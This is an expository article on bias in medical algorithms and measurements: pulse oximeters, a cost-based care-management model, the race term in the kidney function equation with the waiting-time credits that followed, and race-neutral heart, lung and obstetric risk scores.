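The FDA first warned about skin pigmentation and oximeters in February 2021. In November 2022 its expert panel found that the devices' uneven performance increased the risk to patients with dark skin, though other factors, such as poor blood flow, explained some of the difference. The panel also wanted oximeters to be more accurate overall. Accuracy is usually measured by the root mean square difference between the oximeter's readings and those from arterial blood, and a single figure for everyone can hide a much larger error in one group. If 85 per cent of readings come from light-skinned people with an error of 2 points, and 15 per cent from dark-skinned people with an error of 4, the combined figure is only 2.4.

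The draft guidance of January 2025 recommends how manufacturers should test new oximeters. According to MedTech Dive, a trade news site, the FDA also wants companies to re-examine devices it has already cleared, and plans to list online those labelled as performing equally well across skin tones. None of these recommendations is binding. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, more than five years after the first warning. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that month that a final version was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year.

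### Predicting cost instead of illness

Accurate measurements can still mislead if they measure the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such models were applied to about 200 million people a year. The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 per cent for this help and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45 per cent.

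The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. It did not use race. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, averaging $5,147 and $4,995 respectively at the median score.

Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of Black and white patients with equal scores. If the score were unbiased, the two groups should have the same average health at every score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses could be biased if doctors had missed more illness in one group, so the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, kidney function, anaemia, cholesterol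 and blood pressure.

The gap arose because the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so something else must explain the lower spending, perhaps transport, time off work, mistrust or the way doctors treated them. Comparing average spending alone would have missed this difference, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more overall ($8,442 a year against $7,540).

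The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, to see how much the choice of target mattered. The table shows the patients each model placed in its top 3 per cent.

| Target variable | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
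| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. The study's best-known figure, a rise in that share from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a different exercise, in which the researchers started with the original model's selections and replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise shows the size of the bias at that threshold, but no retrained model achieved it.

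The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. This repair needed no fairness constraint. Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have made things worse by taking places away from Black patients, because they made up about 12 per cent of the hospital's records but 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold. Equalized odds would have been little use as long as cost was the "true" outcome it was checked against.

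Human review did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 per cent were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but picked them at random, 18.3 per cent would have been Black, compared with 26.9 per cent if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

The best target is still debatable. The number of chronic conditions measures clinical need, but the programme was meant for the people who would benefit most from extra help. Health systems assumed that the people with the greatest need were also those who would benefit most. Avoidable cost may be a closer measure of who would benefit, since the programme works mainly by preventing emergencies, but this cost also depends on who goes to hospital.

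### Who saw a doctor

Using a diagnosis as the target instead of a bill can still understate need, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* tests this effect on a US survey of 18,000 adults, which gave everyone a blood test for diabetes and asked whether a doctor had ever diagnosed it. The researchers trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then compared its predictions with a fuller record that counted anyone with either a diagnosis or a positive blood test. The model underestimated risk in every group, and most for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Unequal access to doctors is a likely reason, since Black patients tend to visit primary care less often than white patients in similar health.

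Such a model can be perfectly calibrated against diagnoses. Suppose that doctors never diagnose diabetes wrongly, but find only a share d of the cases in group a. Then, for people with characteristics x,

P(diagnosed | x, a) = d × P(diabetes | x, a).

Suppose two people each have a 2 per cent chance of having diabetes, but doctors diagnose 80 per cent of cases in the first person's group and 50 per cent in the second's. A model that accurately predicts diagnoses will give them risks of 1.6 and 1 per cent. At the study's screening threshold of 1.5 per cent, only the first person gets a test. Cases in the second group then stay undiagnosed, and the next model is trained on data with the same gap. Including race as an input can sometimes make up for poor records elsewhere, but here it would help the model give the second group lower risks because doctors miss more of its cases.

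The survey could reveal the problem because it gave people a blood test whether or not a doctor had thought they needed one. Most hospital data include no such test.

### Who was already being treated

Good treatment can also hide need. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, and according to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

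The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Suppose 20 per cent of them would have died at home, but only 5 per cent died in intensive care, while 10 per cent of other patients died. In the records, asthma would appear to halve the risk. The 5 per cent figure is a fair prediction for an asthma patient who will get intensive care, but a hospital using it to decide whom to send home would send home some of the patients in most danger. For that decision, the hospital needs the risk without treatment, P(Y⁰ = 1), but the records contain the risk with treatment.

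The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which on one dataset ranked 86 per cent of patient pairs correctly, against 77 per cent for logistic regression. The researchers decided against using the networks on patients because, although they knew how to fix the asthma problem, they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received prompt care and so appeared to be at low risk in the data.

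Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on 14,199 of the project's patients, using a method that draws a separate graph for the effect of each input. Asthma again appeared to lower risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected the same cause. An expert can delete or redraw these graphs, but deleting the one for asthma makes the model treat asthma as harmless. Estimating the real danger requires other evidence. Withholding intensive care at random would supply that evidence but would usually be unethical.

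The same model also reflected selective testing. Patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked well. If people in one group went untested because they lived far from a laboratory, a model could wrongly predict a lower risk for them too. Comparing testing rates among patients with the same symptoms would help detect this. A high share of positive results in one group is a weaker warning sign, because it may mean either that doctors wait until those patients are sicker before testing them or that the disease is more common in that group.

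### Real differences with unjust causes

A difference can pass all these checks and still result from injustice. At the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses and white patients 1.2, and blood tests showed that Black patients' diabetes was also less well controlled. Poverty and past neglect may explain much of this difference, but the patients still need the care. For example, a patient whose kidneys were damaged by ten years of untreated diabetes needs treatment now, whoever was to blame.

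Poor access to care can raise a group's real need while lowering the need recorded in its bills and diagnoses. A developer who sees that the records are unjust, and adjusts them until this group looks as ill as one with better access, would still understate its need.

Some formal definitions of fairness could stop a model from using real differences in need. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would have been the same if the person had belonged to another group. This makes sense for the paper's example, a visa application. But if discrimination helped cause a patient's kidney disease, the patient might have been healthy had they belonged to another group, and a strict version of the rule would stop a model from using the disease to predict need. Whether the injustice should change what a hospital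 does about the difference is a moral question that better records can't resolve.

### When there is nothing to check against

Some needs have no independent measure. No blood test shows how much pain someone is in, so the record depends on what the patient reports and whether the doctor believes it. People who never reach a hospital are missing from its data. Capacity to benefit is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. A randomised trial can estimate the average benefit for a group, but many treatments have no trial large enough to compare benefit between groups.

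More data of the same kind will not settle these cases. Kusner and Loftus point out that several causal explanations can usually fit one dataset, and they recommend testing how far a conclusion depends on unobserved factors. A simple test is to calculate how large an error would have to be to explain the whole difference. In the Stanford records described earlier, 0.7 per cent of patients under 30 died in hospital, against 4 per cent of those aged 75 to 89. For the true rates to be equal, the records would have to omit more than four in five deaths among the younger patients, which is not credible. Readmission rates varied only from 4.0 to 5.6 per cent across the age groups. That gap would be explained if the records omitted 29 per cent of readmissions in the group with the lowest rate, which could happen if those patients were often readmitted to a different hospital.

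The 2025 analysis by Pfohl and colleagues shows which performance gaps to expect when the records are accurate, but it can't establish that the records are accurate. Neher and Wolfson's 2026 method addresses the asthma problem more directly by estimating how patients would have fared without treatment. Like other methods of this type, it works only if the records include everything important that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. It also needs some similar patients who went untreated. If every pneumonia patient with asthma had gone to intensive care, the records could not show how many would have died at home.

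## What did removing race from the kidney function equation change?

For about two decades, US laboratories reported two estimates of kidney function from one blood test, a higher one for Black patients and a lower one for everyone else. Doctors used the estimate to help decide who could join the transplant waiting list, and some patients have sued over the equation. Some heart, lung and cancer scores have also included race, but the kidney equation is easier to judge than most medical models because doctors can also measure kidney function directly.

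The equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Doctors state it in millilitres per minute for a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres, or ml/min for short. A rate that stays below 60 counts as chronic kidney disease, and in the United States a patient can start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below. To measure GFR, a clinic injects a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate, and tracks how fast it leaves the body. This is too slow and costly for routine care, so laboratories calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from the level of creatinine in the blood.

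Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. Healthy kidneys filter it out, so a high level usually means the kidneys are failing, but the level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist in Boston, gave Titus (2021) two examples: a bodybuilder whose kidneys work better than the creatinine level suggests, and a patient wasted by liver disease whose kidneys work worse. Age and sex account for some of this variation, since women and older people tend to have less muscle. The dispute is about whether to use race to account for more of it.

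### Where the multiplier came from

Race entered the calculation in 1999, with an equation based on 1,628 kidney patients. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, only 187 of them were Black, and the study's staff assigned each patient's race without explicit criteria, probably by skin colour. Black patients had higher measured filtration rates than other patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the researchers multiplied the estimates for Black patients by about 1.2. In 2009 the research group Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) calculated a multiplier of 1.159, using data from ten studies on 8,254 people, nearly a third of them Black.

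The researchers obtained this number by regressing the logarithm of measured GFR on age, sex, race and the logarithm of creatinine. A term added on a logarithmic scale becomes a multiplier on the ordinary scale, so the figure means that measured GFR was 15.9 per cent higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. The figure does not explain the difference, and *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI* questions whether a figure from US data suits Black patients in other countries.

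With Scr as the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black],

where κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, and α is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women. In 2021 CKD-EPI fitted the equation again to the same data without a race term:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female],

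with α now −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. When creatinine is above κ, as it is in anyone with failing kidneys, the "min" factor equals 1 and drops out. The other coefficients changed too, so the new equation differs from the old one with the multiplier crossed out, which some hospitals had already adopted.

### Two men near the transplant threshold

The table applies both equations to men aged 55.

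| Creatinine (mg/dl) | Patient | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | Black | 20.7 | 19.1 |
| 3.6 | Not Black | 17.8 | 19.1 |
| 3.3 | Black | 23.0 | 21.2 |
| 3.3 | Not Black | 19.8 | 21.2 |

Under the old equation, a 55-year-old Black man reached the threshold of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.70, and any other man of that age reached it at 3.27. Under the new equation, both reach it at 3.47. The Black man with a creatinine of 3.6, who was just above the threshold under the old equation, can now start earning waiting time. The man who isn't Black, with a creatinine of 3.3, used to qualify and no longer does.

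The second man might still get on the list. Transplant programmes may use any formula without a race variable, according to Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*. A formula based on a different blood test might put him below 20.

### Checking the equations against measured function

CKD-EPI tested the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, from 12 studies it had not used to build the equations. The table shows the median error in ml/min. The equations in the last three rows use cystatin C, a second substance in the blood.

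| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, no race term | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both markers, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
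| Both markers, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Deleting the multiplier gave Black participants the largest error in the table. Refitting the equation halved that error but gave everyone else an error of about the same size in the opposite direction, so the gap between the groups stayed at 7.6. When the researchers varied the weight of Black participants in the fitting data from none to all, the error in each group changed but the gap did not. As with the stroke model without age as an input, no single formula could be right for both groups.

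By another measure, the new equation's accuracy is more equal between the groups. The 2009 equation came within 30 per cent of the measured rate for 85 per cent of Black participants and 90 per cent of others, while the 2021 equation did so for about 87 per cent of both. That margin is wide, though, since an estimate of 50 would count as accurate for a patient whose measured rate was anywhere from 38 to 71.

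A later comparison used 33,889 patients whose doctors had ordered a direct measurement of GFR. For Black patients, the 2009 equation underestimated GFR by 1.3 ml/min and the 2021 equation by 6.1. For other patients, the 2009 equation underestimated it by 3.1 and the 2021 equation was almost exactly right. The group each equation misjudged therefore differed between the two datasets, perhaps partly because the studies measured GFR by different methods. When CKD-EPI adjusted its test data for those methods, the 2009 equation was unbiased for Black participants. But in both datasets, removing race widened the gap between the groups' errors, from 3.2 to 7.6 ml/min in the first and from about 1.8 to 5.9 in the second.

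These averages are weak evidence about transplants, because most of the people tested had much healthier kidneys. Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in CKD-EPI's test had a measured rate below 30. The larger comparison included the threshold of 20, where transplant waiting time begins. Its score weighed the patients whom the new equation moved to the correct side of that threshold against those it moved to the wrong side. The score improved by 6.4 per cent for Black patients, with a margin of error from almost zero to 12, and worsened by 5.1 per cent for other patients. So the new equation was less accurate for Black patients on average but probably more accurate for them at that threshold.

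### Why creatinine still differs between groups

Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tried to find out what the race term was standing in for. They directly measured GFR in 1,248 US adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. Black participants had 10.7 per cent more creatinine than others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. A model that used only creatinine, age and sex underestimated Black participants' GFR by 4 ml/min, compared with 1.1 ml/min when race was included.

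The usual explanation for the race term, that Black people have more muscle, accounted for at most part of it. When the researchers adjusted for height, lean mass, an electrical measurement of body tissue and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine, the term fell from 12.8 per cent to 8.7 per cent. Diet was an unlikely explanation, because Black participants reported eating less protein, and the kidneys' active secretion of creatinine did not differ between the groups. Genetic ancestry predicted GFR about as well as race did.

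Hsu and colleagues caution that social and economic conditions linked to race could still be responsible. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* points to a partial biological cause. It links higher creatinine to variants of a gene that helps the body make creatine, which muscle breaks down into creatinine. The variants are more common in people with African ancestry, but many Black patients presumably don't carry them, so a single multiplier for everyone classed as Black would give inaccurate estimates of kidney function for some of those patients.

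Cystatin C avoids most of this problem. Nearly all the body's cells produce this protein at a steady rate, and the kidneys filter it out. In the study by Hsu and colleagues, its level differed by only 0.03 per cent between Black and other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation using cystatin C, age and sex was within about 0.3 ml/min for both groups, and adding race did not improve it. In CKD-EPI's tests, the equation that combined creatinine and cystatin C without race came within 30 per cent of the measured rate for about 91 per cent of people in each group, a higher share than with either marker alone. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* notes that both research teams saw cystatin C as a promising way to estimate GFR without race.

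Cystatin C has its own weaknesses, and *The new GFR equations* (Merchant, Gadegbeku and colleagues, 2023) lists obesity, smoking, inflammation, thyroid disease and steroid drugs among the things that can change its level. The test also costs more than a creatinine test. In 2020 Medicare paid $18.52 for cystatin C and $5.12 for creatinine, according to *Reassessing the Inclusion of Race in Diagnosing Kidney Diseases* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues). US laboratories run more than 250 million creatinine tests a year, so adding cystatin C to every one would cost about $4.6 billion a year at that price. Only about 2 per cent of laboratories ran cystatin C tests themselves in 2021, according to Titus.

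### Which error does harm

Whether a high or a low estimate harms a patient depends on the decision that follows from it.

| Decision | If the estimate is too high | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant waiting list | The patient starts earning time late | The patient starts early, perhaps ahead of someone sicker |
| Drug dosing | The drug can build up to a harmful level | The patient gets a weak dose or no drug |
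| Kidney donation | The donor may keep too little kidney function | The hospital turns away a suitable donor |
| Diagnosis | Kidney disease goes untreated | A healthy person gets a diagnosis, with worry and perhaps dearer insurance |

A lower eGFR can help a patient qualify for a kidney transplant, but it can also rule out metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors stop when eGFR falls below 30. A 55-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 2.5 has an eGFR of 32.1 under the old equation and 29.6 under the new one, so he would now lose the drug. If the new equation underestimates his kidney function, he would lose it unnecessarily. Merchant and colleagues cite a study of cancer drugs in Black patients in which equations with and without race led to different dosing or eligibility advice for 18 per cent of them. Lower estimates can also exclude Black patients from clinical trials, transplants of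 other organs and scans that use contrast dye.

The choice of equation may soon matter more for drug dosing. For decades, doctors adjusted doses with a 1976 formula that has no race term and is based on data from 249 men. The medical news site HCPLive (2026) describes a shift from that formula to the 2021 equation.

Living donors usually have healthy kidneys, but a hospital must be sure that one kidney will last them a lifetime. Yi warns in *The limits of eGFR in renal donor selection* that small variations in the estimate can change whether a hospital accepts a donor. The 2021 equation makes it more likely that a hospital will reject a Black donor based on the estimate alone. Rejection can also harm the intended recipient, who is often a relative.

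The change affects more people through diagnosis than in any other way. CKD-EPI applied the old and new equations to a national health survey and projected the results to all US adults. Under the new equation, the projected number with chronic kidney disease would rise from 4.56 to 5.18 million among Black adults and fall from 25.17 to 22.02 million among other adults. The new equation corrects the classification of some people whose diagnosis changes and misclassifies others.

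### The task force's choice

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation, a patients' organisation, and the American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney specialists, set up a task force to decide what to do. Hospitals were already making changes on their own. San Francisco General, for example, had kept both estimates but relabelled them "high muscle mass" and "low muscle mass". Neil Powe, the hospital's chief of medicine and the task force's co-chair, told Titus that this "stereotyped ethnic groups even more".

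Delgado, Baweja and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, explain how the task force narrowed 26 approaches to five and compared them on six criteria:

- whether laboratories had the test and could run it to a common standard
- how easily they could adopt the approach
- how diverse the people behind the equation were
- how well it matched measured GFR
- what it would do to care, public health statistics and research
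- how well it served patients' concerns

The task force ruled out many options because the studies behind them lacked diversity. According to Titus, seven of the 12 approaches that did not use race came from studies with no Black participants. The task force recommended that every US laboratory adopt the 2021 creatinine equation immediately. It also called for research into better markers and wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm results in people who have or are at risk of kidney disease.

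One reason the task force gave was that the equation's potential consequences "do not disproportionately affect any one group". That is true of the size of the errors in CKD-EPI's test, 3.6 ml/min for Black participants and 3.9 for others, but the errors run in opposite directions. In its interim report, the task force had said that an equation should not have disproportionate bias for any race, yet the gap in bias between the groups is larger with the 2021 equation than with the one it replaced.

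Williams (2023) makes a related objection in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the old equations led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR, as a fair test should. Williams cites a projection that the new equation removes a chronic kidney disease diagnosis from 5.51 million adults who aren't Black, well above the 3.15 million implied by CKD-EPI's figures, perhaps because the projections used different survey data. Hsu and colleagues also opposed dropping race from equations based on creatinine, but recommended switching to cystatin C instead of keeping the race multiplier.

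Supporters of the change reply that race is a poor input even when it improves average accuracy. The old equation sorted everyone into two categories, which made little sense for people of mixed ancestry and required someone to decide who counted as Black. This argument is strong because the evidence for the multiplier came from the same rough categories. Cynthia Delgado, the task force's other co-chair, told Titus that patients would no longer worry that their treatment depended on how they looked.

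A second reply is that the new errors are smaller than the uncertainty doctors already accept in any single estimate. This is convincing for a doctor who follows a patient's results over several years, but less so when a cutoff makes 20.7 too high and 19.1 low enough. A confirmatory cystatin C test would help in those cases if the patient's hospital offers it.

It was also unclear how much harm the multiplier had done. In their interim report, Delgado and colleagues wrote that nobody had conclusively traced racial disparities in care to it. Before Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston dropped the multiplier in 2017, 26 per cent of its Black patients and 70 per cent of its white patients joined the transplant list before starting dialysis. The Black share rose steadily afterwards, but Titus reports that only nine patients qualified earlier as a direct result of the lower estimates,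 by an average of 476 days. So few cases are unlikely to explain most of the gap between Black and white patients.

### Giving back lost waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, barred race-based formulas starting in July 2022, but patients whose earlier estimates had been too high were still behind in the queue. OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* sets out a second rule to make up for this. The board approved the rule in December 2022, it took effect on 5 January 2023, and hospitals had until 3 January 2024 to review their lists. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* incorrectly dates the announcement to December 2023 instead of December 2022.

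To claim the credit, a hospital must find an old test result for a Black candidate that gave an eGFR above 20 when the equation included race and gives 20 or below when it omits race. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test. If the man with a creatinine of 3.6 had that result in March 2019 but did not start earning waiting time until November 2020, his hospital could move his start date back by 20 months.

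Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation of the rule in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that it covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1 per cent of them Black, and that 21,119 received credits by June 2025. The median credit was 1.7 years, and the credits totalled 51,061 years. The researchers compared transplant rates before and after the rule took effect, looking for a sudden jump beyond the earlier trend. Among Black candidates, the rate rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings.

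Other results suggest that the credits caused the increase. Waiting time helps patients get a kidney from a dead donor, but a living donor can donate to a chosen person at any time. HCPLive reports that transplants from dead donors rose among Black candidates, both before and after dialysis, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. Lyden and colleagues analysed national transplant registry data and also found that transplants from dead donors rose for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. They found no apparent difference between the groups in how deaths on the waiting list changed over time.

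After the initial jump, the transplant rate among Black candidates fell by 0.10 transplants per 1,000 listings each month. The rate for other candidates fell at the same pace, so Black candidates did not lose their gain relative to others. Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, said in HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* that the rates had flattened because the policy made up for a past disadvantage, and that getting on to the list remains the main obstacle.

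### Who received no credit

Fewer than a third of Black candidates received a waiting-time credit, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). Some had no extra time to claim because their kidney disease was not diagnosed until they needed dialysis, when waiting time starts anyway. Others may have qualified but had no proof. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one transplant centre considered eligible. Credits went to 109 of them, while 104 lacked the required laboratory records. Another 26 had already left the list, 26 had received a transplant and nine had died.

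Old test results may be scattered across hospitals in different states, and some transplant centres have more staff to search for them. Jesse Schold, who studied the policy's first year, found large differences between centres. Schold told Glasgow (2026, *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*) that patients with better access to care probably also had better access to their old results. The credit therefore misses people whose need nobody recorded, as a model trained on diagnoses does. It also cannot help patients who were never referred for a transplant.

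### The effect on other candidates

Each donated kidney can go to only one person, so moving some candidates up the list moves others down. Khazanchi and colleagues found that the transplant rate for candidates who were not Black did not change significantly when the rule took effect, rising by 0.6 transplants per 1,000 listings. Ebony Boulware, a doctor who was not involved in the study, wrote that the findings suggest the policy did not harm people of other races.

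The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it seems. If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, 5.3 extra transplants per 1,000 Black listings would have meant about 2.4 fewer per 1,000 listings among everyone else, because that group is more than twice as large. To rule out a loss of that size, the estimate of 0.6 would need a margin of error smaller than 3.

The number of kidneys also changed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the overall transplant rate rose during the study, so other candidates could have kept their previous rate while missing out on some of the increase. The study makes a large loss to other groups unlikely, but it doesn't rule out longer waits for some people. Those waits would not necessarily have been unfair, since some of those candidates had been ahead only because of the old equation's effect on others. Researchers could estimate how many people waited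 longer by simulating the waiting list with and without the credits, using the kidneys that actually became available.

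## What happens when race is taken out of other risk scores?

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) listed the kidney equation among 13 race-adjusted tools in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and asked how each adjustment affected patients' care. The effect depended on how doctors used the result. One heart failure score, which predicts the risk of death, adds three points for anyone who isn't Black. Black patients therefore appear to be at lower risk, and doctors may be slower to send them to a specialist. A heart surgery calculator instead raises a low-risk patient's predicted risk of dying in a bypass operation from 0.492 to 0.586 per cent if the patient is Black, which might make a surgeon less willing to operate.

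The evidence for the adjustments also varied. A score for kidney stones gave 3 of its 13 points for not being Black, but other researchers tested it on new patients and found that race did not predict who had a stone, so removing that term does not make the score less accurate. For the other tools, Vyas and colleagues proposed that doctors ask whether the evidence is robust, whether a plausible cause explains the difference, and whether the adjustment would reduce or worsen inequality.

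### Heart disease

From 2013, US doctors estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke with the Pooled Cohort Equations, which use age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, smoking, diabetes and race. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor recalls dreading the question "Black, White, or other?", which meant guessing a patient's race or asking. In 2023 the American Heart Association released PREVENT, a replacement that does not use race. US guidelines adopted it for blood pressure treatment in 2025 and for cholesterol treatment in 2026.

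Comparing who qualifies for statins under PREVENT and under the old equations does not show the effect of dropping race alone, because PREVENT also uses newer data and takes kidney function into account. It gives most people a lower risk estimate than the old equations did.

In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of race in the old equations. They calculated each person's risk as if that person belonged to each racial group in turn, then averaged the results, weighting each group by how common it was among people with the same other characteristics. The averaged version underestimated risk for Black patients, but 98 per cent of people got the same advice about statins from it as from the original equations.

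### Lung function

Changing the standards for lung function affects many more decisions. A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out and how quickly. Doctors compare the reading with a normal value for healthy non-smokers of the same age, sex and height. US machines traditionally lowered this normal value by 10 to 15 per cent for Black patients and 4 to 6 per cent for Asian patients. In 2022 the Global Lung Function Initiative, an international research group, introduced equations without race, which in effect average the old values across racial groups. By 2024 the American Thoracic Society endorsed only these equations.

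A 72-year-old Black woman on the 2020 US waiting list for a lung transplant could blow out 1.96 litres of air. The old equations put this at 75 per cent of normal, and the new ones put it at 65 per cent, because her "normal" value rises from about 2.6 to 3.0 litres. Under the scoring rules of the time, the change would have moved her up 150 places on a list of 1,399 people and shortened her expected wait by almost five weeks. (The current US system for allocating lungs no longer uses spirometry.)

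The same drop from 75 to 65 per cent would put an injured worker in a more severe class of impairment, which can mean more compensation. But it would disqualify an applicant to the fire service, which requires at least 70 per cent.

National projections suggest that the new equations could change the diagnosis of breathing impairment for 12.5 million people in the United States. The table shows some of the projected net changes. "Restricted breathing" here means a low reading without signs of blocked airways.

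| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Findings of restricted breathing | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe impairment rating at work | 638,000 more | 938,000 fewer |
| Disqualified from firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Yearly disability payments to veterans | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

The firefighting figures include many people who would never apply for the job. The Department of Veterans Affairs has questioned the projections and expects a smaller effect, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *How to cover the new race-free lung function calculator* (2024).

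It is hard to say which equations are right. Both sets rank people about equally well by their risk of breathing problems, hospital stays, new lung disease and death. But a diagnosis depends on whether a reading falls below a cutoff, and the new equations move more Black patients below it. As a result, they catch more Black patients who are ill but also flag more who are not. Among white patients, they miss more who are ill and flag fewer who are not.

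The old equations assumed that healthy Black people naturally have smaller lung volumes. If some of the supposedly healthy people in the original data had lung damage from something like polluted air, the race adjustment would have treated that damage as normal. Researchers still don't know how many of the new findings are previously undetected disease rather than false alarms.

This uncertainty matters for surgery. In one experiment, surgeons were less likely to recommend removing part of a Black patient's lung to treat cancer when they were given race-neutral results. Fewer such recommendations could deny some patients a cure and spare others an operation their lungs could not withstand.

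Mass General Brigham's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments* describes another proposal, to make amends to patients whose disability or workers' compensation payments may have been too low under the old equations. The proposal resembles the credit kidney patients received for lost waiting time.

### Birth after a caesarean

The third replacement concerns women who have had a caesarean and are deciding whether to try for a vaginal birth next time. A successful vaginal birth means a faster recovery and fewer complications in later pregnancies. The old calculator estimated the chance of success, p, with a logistic regression, in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds:

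ln[p / (1 − p)] = (other terms) − 0.671 [if Black] − 0.680 [if Hispanic].

If a white woman's estimated chance was 70 per cent, an otherwise identical Black woman's was 54 per cent. Vyas and colleagues asked what a doctor should do for a woman from the Dominican Republic who identifies as both Black and Hispanic. Subtracting both terms would lower her estimate to 38 per cent, and the guidelines had no instruction on whether to do so.

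Marital status and type of insurance also correlated with success in the underlying study, but the calculator's developers left them out. This makes it more likely that race was partly a proxy for social circumstances. The estimate could also influence the outcome, because a doctor who saw a low figure might not offer a trial of labour, and the woman would then have another caesarean even if she could have given birth vaginally. Women who aren't white already have more caesareans in the United States.

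According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, the Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network removed race in 2021 from its calculator, which estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. If the old difference between racial and ethnic groups was real, the new estimate may be too optimistic for some Black and Hispanic women, and a failed attempt usually ends in an unplanned caesarean. But the woman can weigh that risk with her doctor, and her choice doesn't take treatment away from anyone else.

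### When race makes a score more accurate

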